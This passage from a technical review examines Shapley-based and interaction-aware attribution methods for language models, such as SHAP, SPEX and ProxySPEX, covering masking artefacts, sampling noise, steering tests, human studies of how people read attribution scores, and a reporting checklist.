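As the number of masks grew, the additive LASSO fit levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is better evidence of interactions than the size of the gap at any one number of masks, because an additive fit with few masks may do badly only for lack of data. When adding masks no longer improves the fit, the additive form itself is limiting it.

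The surrogates with interactions were no longer than a list of token scores. ProxySPEX needed roughly 200 Fourier coefficients for a review, which is fewer than one per word, since the reviews had at least 256 words. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX kept 82 coefficients on average.

### Removing the most influential tokens

Both teams also tested how well the surrogates identify the tokens that matter most. For a given number r, they used each surrogate to select the r tokens whose removal it predicted would change the output most. They then removed those tokens from the intact input and measured the actual change.

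Interactions can change which word a surrogate selects for removal even when r is 1. Suppose either of two words is enough to add 1 to the output, and a third word adds 0.4 regardless of the others. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. An additive surrogate with these scores selects one of the first two words, but removing it leaves the output unchanged because the other remains. A surrogate that includes the interaction selects the third word, and removing it lowers the output by 0.4.

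On inputs of 32 to 63 parts, SPEX found more influential sets than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA, and did about as well on reviews as methods that score every pair. On longer inputs, where scoring every pair wasn't feasible, it did better than all the additive methods. The tokens that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than those LASSO chose. With the same number of masks, SPEX beat LASSO only on the reviews, because it needs more runs to find the interactions.

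### Sentences that people marked

Kang and colleagues checked each method's interactions against the sentences people had marked as supporting the answer to each HotpotQA question. They took each method's ten strongest interactions, calculated the fraction of sentences in each interaction that people had marked, and averaged the ten fractions. SPEX scored higher at every number of masks than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, which both used groups of up to three sentences.

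Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, question how well these labels suit the task. The labels are a flat set of the sentences people considered necessary, and they don't show which ones the model combined. Yu is also one of the researchers behind SPEX.

Recovery can't show whether SPEX has identified interactions correctly. Two marked sentences get full credit as a pair whether the model needs both or treats one as a duplicate of the other, and they also get full credit as two separate entries. Listing groups can also raise the score. If people marked three sentences, a list of ten single sentences can score at most 0.3, while a ten-entry list that includes all seven groups those three can form scores at least 0.7. High recovery is good evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but testing the interactions would require removing the sentences separately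 and together.

Sanchez and Yu also object that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets. They argue that explanation methods should have to work on dozens of varied tasks, as early supervised learning models did.

### Masks that delete half the text

The most serious objection to these R² figures is that random masks delete about half the text, while a reader usually wants to know what would happen if one word were missing. For a 100-token prompt, the chance that such a mask removes five tokens or fewer is less than one in a billion trillion, so even 10,000 test masks produce no lightly edited versions of the prompt.

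A surrogate can have a high R² and still make large errors near the intact prompt. Suppose the word "excellent" adds 1 to the output, and a particular ten-token phrase adds another 1 if it is complete. Random masks almost never leave the phrase complete, so a surrogate that includes "excellent" and ignores the phrase has an R² of 0.996. But deleting any one of the eleven tokens from the intact prompt lowers the output by 1, and the surrogate predicts no change for the ten in the phrase. R² can also be low for a model that responds almost additively to small edits, if it responds erratically when about half the tokens are missing.

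Damaged text may also change how the model behaves. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of the chosen interventions and the model was trained on the kind of input those interventions produce. Masking meets the second condition only if the model saw masked contexts in training. A high R² on random masks is evidence only for the first condition.

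Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the resulting distortion, known as missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one example, a classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but called the scan healthy when black squares covered irrelevant areas, even though the tumour was still visible. They found that the bias grows with the share of the input that is missing, so half-empty prompts are poorly suited to studying a model.

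They also offer a remedy that takes little compute. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, chosen so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on intact inputs. The correction reduced the bias in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, and it made LIME and SHAP rankings more accurate on brain scans. Using a separate correction for each share of missing features worked best.

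This remedy has two drawbacks for measuring interactions. It counts every changed prediction as an error, although a model should change its answer when the masked words contained the evidence. Separate corrections can also create interactions, even in an additive model. If the correction adds c₀, c₁ or c₂ to the output when zero, one or two tokens are present, it adds c₂ − 2c₁ + c₀ to the interaction of a pair.

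The removal tests are stronger evidence against the objection because they start from the intact input. In these tests, surrogates fitted to random masks still chose more influential tokens when they included interactions, so their advantage isn't limited to half-masked text. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), an overview of SPEX and ProxySPEX, also presents removal as central to the approach. But the comparison of SLALOM with SHAP showed that a method can identify the right tokens and still misestimate the size of their effects.

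The same objection applies to Shapley scores. In a 100-token prompt, contexts that keep at least 90 of the other 99 tokens get only a tenth of the weight in a token's score. Measuring small edits directly is therefore a better way to learn their effects. Measuring the effect of deleting each token on its own takes 101 runs of the model, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all 100 effects when the model's outputs are sufficiently stable.

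*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes a compromise between deletion effects and Shapley values. The method slides a window over the prompt, computes Shapley values for the parts inside it while keeping everything outside, and averages each part's values over the windows that contain it. With a window of three parts, at most three are missing from any input. A window of one gives deletion effects, and a window as long as the prompt gives ordinary Shapley values. The scores include interactions between neighbours, but two words that duplicate each other both score 0 if they are too far apart to share a window, and efficiency no longer holds.

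### Answers that change from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues prove that this can break efficiency. With two parts a and b, the output for a alone enters the calculation twice, each time with a weight of one half. It is added when computing a's gain over the empty input and subtracted when computing b's gain over a. The two uses cancel in the total only if the output is the same both times. If it is 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second, the scores sum to 0.1 too much.

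Storing one answer for each subset and reusing it restores efficiency. With ten parts, it also reduces the number of answers needed from about 10,000 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several new answers each time a subset is evaluated makes the scores steadier but doesn't restore exact efficiency. An analyst could get both steadier scores and exact efficiency by storing the averages.

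They tested the methods on gpt-4.1-mini at a low temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, and the output was the similarity in meaning between the new answer and the original. They used Shapley values computed from fresh answers as the standard. As the number of symptoms varied, scores from stored answers stayed closest to that standard, while deletion effects fluctuated the most. However, the standard is itself noisy, and a deletion effect can differ from a Shapley value without being wrong.

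Randomness in a model's answers also lowers R². If the average outputs are perfectly additive but sampling adds noise with a quarter of their variance, the correct additive function has an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Storing the answers makes this problem harder to see, because the noise in each one then looks like an interaction. SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid the problem by computing the probability of the original answer instead of generating new ones, so sampling noise can't explain their lead over additive methods. TokenSHAP does generate new answers, so this noise can affect it.

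### A steering test on internal features

Another way to test scores is to change something inside the model and see whether the scores predict the result. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, testing scores for internal features rather than tokens. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vector into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

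The researchers trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict the sentiment of a film review sentence from these features, and computed SHAP scores for the probes. They then steered GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between the SHAP scores of 116 features and the effects of steering them.

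| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, and neither of their correlations with the effects' direction differed significantly from zero. In repeated tests on random sets of 20 features, no individual correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

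The linear probe has no interactions, so interactions within it can't explain the failure. One likely reason is that SHAP was applied to the probes, while steering tested GPT-2 itself. Averaging may also explain much of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both groups come from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance, and a negative difference gives the score the opposite sign from the weight.

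Scores for individual sentences did somewhat better than the averaged scores. When the researchers switched off active features one at a time, the correlation between the individual-sentence scores and the direction of the effect averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the text itself and checked whether SHAP scores identified the features whose activity had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, the scores separated changed from unchanged features with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the area was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

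## Single prompts, and how people read the scores

Averages over hundreds of prompts show how much additive scores leave out, but most people who use an explanation are looking at one prompt. The mistake they are likely to make depends on how the words in that prompt interact. Four examples from the literature, three of them from Kang and colleagues, each lead to a different mistake.

### "Her acting never fails to impress"

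In one film review, additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX instead finds that the two words interact as a double negative. Masking "never" turns the model's output from positive to negative.

Invented outputs show how two negative words can both get positive scores. The rest of the sentence is always present.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
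| "fails" | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

"Never" lowers the output by 1 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 5 when "fails" is present, so its score is the average, 2. "Fails" lowers the output by 2 without "never" and raises it by 4 with it, so its score is 1. The interaction between the two words is 6, which is larger than either score.

The signs are right for the sentence as written, because deleting either word makes the review sound worse. But they mislead a reader who applies them to a different sentence. Given the score of 1 for "fails", the reader would expect the model to output 1 for "Her acting fails to impress", but it outputs −2. A developer might also conclude that the model mistakes "fails" for praise and try to fix a fault it doesn't have.

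### Three sentences out of 128

One HotpotQA question came with 128 sentences of context, three of which people had marked as containing the answer. When Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on it, the strongest three-way interaction was among those three sentences.

Suppose the log-probability of the answer rises by 6 only when all three sentences are present. Each then has a Shapley value of 2, and the other 125 sentences score 0. The right sentences get the high scores, but a reader who wants to shorten the prompt would expect dropping one of them to remove a third of the effect, when it would actually remove all of it.

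The interaction is also easy to misread. Each sentence scores 2, and the three together have a dividend of +6, whether the model needs all three sentences or any one of them is enough. The Fourier coefficient that SPEX computes for the group of three is also the same in both cases. The dividends of the smaller groups differ: they are all 0 if the model needs all three sentences, but if one is enough, each sentence has a dividend of +6 on its own and each pair has one of −6. HotpotQA questions are meant to require several facts, so the model probably did need all three, but it might have learned part of the answer in training. Deleting the sentences one at a time would distinguish the two cases in three extra runs.

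### The altered trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one person instead. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. Pulling the lever now achieves nothing, and the person pulling it may strain themselves because they haven't stretched. The prompt asks whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

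The explained output was the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", so words with negative scores favour the wrong answer. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while the last sentence, about the strain, seemed to help. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Together, these words recall the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

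Someone who saw only the SHAP scores would blame the word "trolley" and might replace it. If SPEX is right, much of the harm comes from "trolley" appearing alongside "pulling" and "lever", so rewording the lever part might help just as much. The model may be recalling a familiar puzzle, but the interaction doesn't prove it. The prompt's 47 words form about 178,000 groups of four, and people can usually find a story to fit whichever group comes out strongest. A better test would be to describe the same situation in other words, such as a wagon and a switch, and check whether the model still gets it wrong.

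Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the prompt correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. The most negative SHAP scores fell on later words such as "pulling" and "lever", and the words around them had positive scores. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence individual negative effects and found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Kang and colleagues tested one change to the prompt, which was to delete that last sentence. This raised accuracy to 20.8%, although the sentence gives a reason for the right answer.

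This result supports the negative effects that SPEX found in the prompt's last sentence. It doesn't prove SHAP wrong, because SHAP gave some words in that sentence positive scores and others negative scores, and only the sum of those scores would predict the effect of deleting the whole sentence. The sentence accounts for only a small part of the failure, since the model was still wrong four times out of five without it.

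### A vote among three numbers

These three examples show what additive scores miss, but a fourth, from the 2023 blog post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, shows what Shapley scores can reveal that single deletions can't. The post is about the working that a model writes out before it answers. In the main experiment, GPT-4 solved school mathematics problems. The experimenter then changed one number in the working by up to 3, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. When the original answer had been right, the new answer was still right 68% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5.

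The post suggests that a model may look at several places in its context and use the most common value. Suppose the number 23 appears three times and the model uses it as long as at least two copies are intact. Changing any one copy then has no effect, so someone reading the deletion effects would conclude that the model ignores all three. If the copies are added in random order, the second one makes the model use 23. Each copy is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓.

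Both numbers are correct. The deletion effect of 0 means that the answer doesn't depend on any single copy, and the score of ⅓ means that each copy contributes to it. The score doesn't show how many copies must change to alter the answer. If one intact copy were enough, each would still score ⅓, because the first copy added would determine the answer. The choice of mask affects whether one copy is enough. The post's Shapley calculations replace numbers with underscores, which don't support a rival value, so one remaining copy could be enough to determine the answer.

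The vote is hypothetical, and the post doesn't demonstrate it on a particular prompt. It says the answers may also stay unchanged because the model treats the altered number as a typo and continues with the correct one. In one worked example, the Shapley scores were more spread out for more capable models. Their average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.80 for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers. This fits the idea that larger models draw on more places at once, but it rests on a single example.

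Researchers choose examples like these because they are striking. Like the theoretical counterexamples, they show that a failure occurs, but not how often. The 92.1% for the trolley problem is GPT-4o mini's error rate on a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often additive scores mislead. Tests over many prompts, such as those of SPEX, give a better idea of how common interactions are. Whether interactions lead to mistakes also depends on how people interpret the scores.

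### Data scientists and SHAP

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build machine-learning models professionally. The researchers trained models on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and planted several problems in the data. Eleven employees of a large technology company then explored a model. Five used SHAP on boosted decision trees, and six used a generalized additive model, which has no interactions and whose components can be displayed directly.

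One planted problem was a pair of columns that both recorded education, which made each look less important than education was. Only 3 of the 11 participants noticed, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Redundant words share credit in a similar way, but here the redundancy was in the data, and the model may not have contained an interaction between the columns. Participants rated their own understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said that SHAP "must be doing something right" because it was a publicly available tool.

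Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools, and asked them to describe what the axes of the charts represented. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and 16.4% were partly right. Another 23.4% did little more than repeat its label, and 54.6% didn't understand the chart. Many of those who got it wrong thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

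The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanation was reasonable. Across all conditions, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use.

People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately than people who saw SHAP's charts, and found the task less demanding. Interactions could be part of the reason, since SHAP's charts summarised trees that may contain them. But the charts also looked different, and the study didn't separate the two possible causes.

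Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether the scores improve decisions. Their 159 participants, mostly students, saw cases that a random forest had classified as positive and judged whether the model was right. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged the model's classifications of ten people as having a high income, first without SHAP scores and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 59% to 61%, but the difference was not significant, and a further test showed that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

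The second experiment used school records with 13 features and also found no significant improvement, but the scores did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who could see that absences had a large score. High scores can therefore draw attention to a feature without helping people make better decisions.

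Weerts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Shapley explanations did make people better at predicting a model's output. That task tests more directly whether people misread the scores, since a person can understand a model well and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. Neither SHAP study involved a language model or text, and neither asked participants to predict what would happen without a feature.

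### Highlighted text and code

A more recent study does involve a language model. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present FeatureSHAP in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. It scores whole parts of a prompt, such as one requirement, instead of single tokens. The researchers asked 37 people to rate its explanations of six GPT-4.1-nano outputs, three from tasks that involved writing code and three from tasks that involved summarising it. They call the participants practitioners, but 18 were doctoral students, 8 were master's students and only 7 worked in industry. All came from the researchers' academic network.

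Participants saw a percentage for each part of the input, with stronger highlights for higher percentages. They rated whether the strongest highlights marked the parts that mattered most to the model (faithfulness) and whether the highlights were useful. Most medians were 4 out of 5, but the median for faithfulness was 3 in one of the code-writing examples. No comparison group saw a different explanation or went without one. Participants also couldn't observe what the model relied on, so they could only judge whether the highlights matched their expectations, and a wrong explanation could match them too.

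One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and would "ignore the non-highlighted things". The paper suggests that when a requirement has a negligible score, either the model ignored it or it was unnecessary. A requirement can also score low because the prompt states it twice in different words. If the explanation relies on deleting one part at a time, both versions can get a low score, although deleting both would change the code.

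This is a real concern for FeatureSHAP, which is fast because it tests few combinations of prompt parts. It evaluated about seven on average for code-writing prompts, whereas a prompt with just six parts has 64. In another test, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into prompts and kept only the cases in which the output didn't change. On the code-writing tasks, FeatureSHAP gave the sentence an average score of 0.010 to 0.029, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for TokenSHAP. But selecting those cases guarantees that deleting the sentence has no effect, so a method based on single deletions should pass easily. They leave measuring interactions between parts to future work.

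Other studies of text give mixed results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with help from an AI. All three kinds of explanation improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but in sentiment classification, explanations added little to what people could already do. In a study of fake reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of participants rated word highlighting negatively, although a few valued it as a quick guide. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

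*CafGa* (2025) let participants group words themselves before the software computed scores for a language model. This can help with interactions, because a phrase such as "never fails" gets one score. People then chose the most helpful of three explanations, one grouped by a person and two by automatic methods. Their choices measure preference, so they can't show whether people understood how the words in a group combined.

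Some researchers test explanations on models instead of human readers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked a language model to predict another model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without an explanation of its first answer. How much the explanation helped depended on its format and on the size of the text units it scored.

Highlights can also show interactions directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes highlights that score pairs of tokens. It also describes highlights that link pairs of longer passages, because two isolated tokens may not mean much together.

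None of these studies tests whether people infer interactions from token highlights, so the evidence that people misread interactions is indirect. Many data scientists can't say what a score means, so most readers probably can't tell which scores depend on other words. A direct test could show one group only the token scores for "never fails" and another group both the scores and the interaction, then ask both groups to predict the output without "never".

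### What a score, a zero, a sign and a ranking support

Some firm conclusions do follow from the definition of the Shapley value. Those in the table hold when the scores are exact, and they apply only to the masked versions of one prompt.

| What the reader sees | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 2 | In some context, adding the token raises the output by at least 2 | Deleting the token lowers the output by 2 |
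| A score of 0 | The token's increases and decreases cancel on average, or it has no effect at all | The token is irrelevant |
| A positive score | The token raises the output in some context | The token raises the output on its own or in the full prompt |
| A higher score than another token | In some context, keeping this token instead of the other gives a higher output | Deleting this token lowers the output more |

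The last row holds because the difference between two scores is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the sets S that contain neither token. If the average is positive, at least one of the terms in it must be positive. If the scores are estimated from a sample of masks, even these conclusions are uncertain when the scores, or the differences between them, are small.

Scores rescaled to sum to 1, like FeatureSHAP's percentages, support fewer conclusions because they give each part's share of the total importance but not how far the output would move. Sarpong and Commey list published claims that similarly read too much into scores, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A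 ranking therefore depends on the attribution method and the way of masking.

A ranking is still useful for deciding which words to test first, starting with the highest-ranked and deleting one at a time. In the invented outputs for "never fails", "never" scores 2, but deleting it lowers the output by 5. A gap like this means the word interacts with others. Measuring the interaction between any two of the words then takes four runs of the model.

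If several words have high scores but deleting any one of them changes nothing, as with the three copies of 23, the analyst should delete them together. A low score also needs checking if the word ought to matter. If a developer's requirement for case-insensitive search scores close to 0, rerunning the model without it is more informative than the score. So is rerunning the model without both it and any other requirement that might imply it.

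Readers may find labels easier to use than additional scores. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) sorts features into inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated and reversed. If these labels have their ordinary meanings, "good" in "not good" is reversed, each half of "Hong Kong" is gated by the other, and "superb" is redundant next to "excellent". The paper doesn't claim to detect interactions more accurately than dedicated indices, but the label "redundant" helps readers avoid a mistake they might make if they saw only a score of 0.5.

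### A checklist for reporting additive scores

Readers can apply these rules only if they know how the analyst produced the scores. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items. The first three specify the question, the next four the method, and the last three the evidence. The right-hand column adds the reason each item matters when tokens interact.

| What to report | Why it matters for interactions |
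|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output number | Words can interact in probabilities but not in log odds |
| 2. The units, any grouping and the display | Splitting a word changes how it shares an interaction |
| 3. The baseline | A different replacement token can change the interactions |
| 4. How the method represents absence | Unnatural gaps can create interactions |
| 5. Which combinations the method samples | Single deletions miss duplicated information |
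| 6. Which axioms hold | Efficiency guarantees the total, not an additive model |
| 7. The number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty | Noise can look like an interaction |
| 8. Sanity checks with a randomised model or data | They test whether scores depend on what the model learned, not how words combine |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | A poor additive fit can be a sign of interactions |
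| 10. Known failure modes in this setting | Negation, idioms and repeated facts belong here |

Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They acknowledge that token scores ignore how words combine to give a sentence its meaning, but none of the ten items directly covers interactions. An analyst could follow the whole list for "never fails" and still leave readers believing that the model treats "fails" as praise. For prompts, it would be useful to add each highly ranked token's deletion effect next to its score, along with the R² of the best additive fit and the masks used to measure it.
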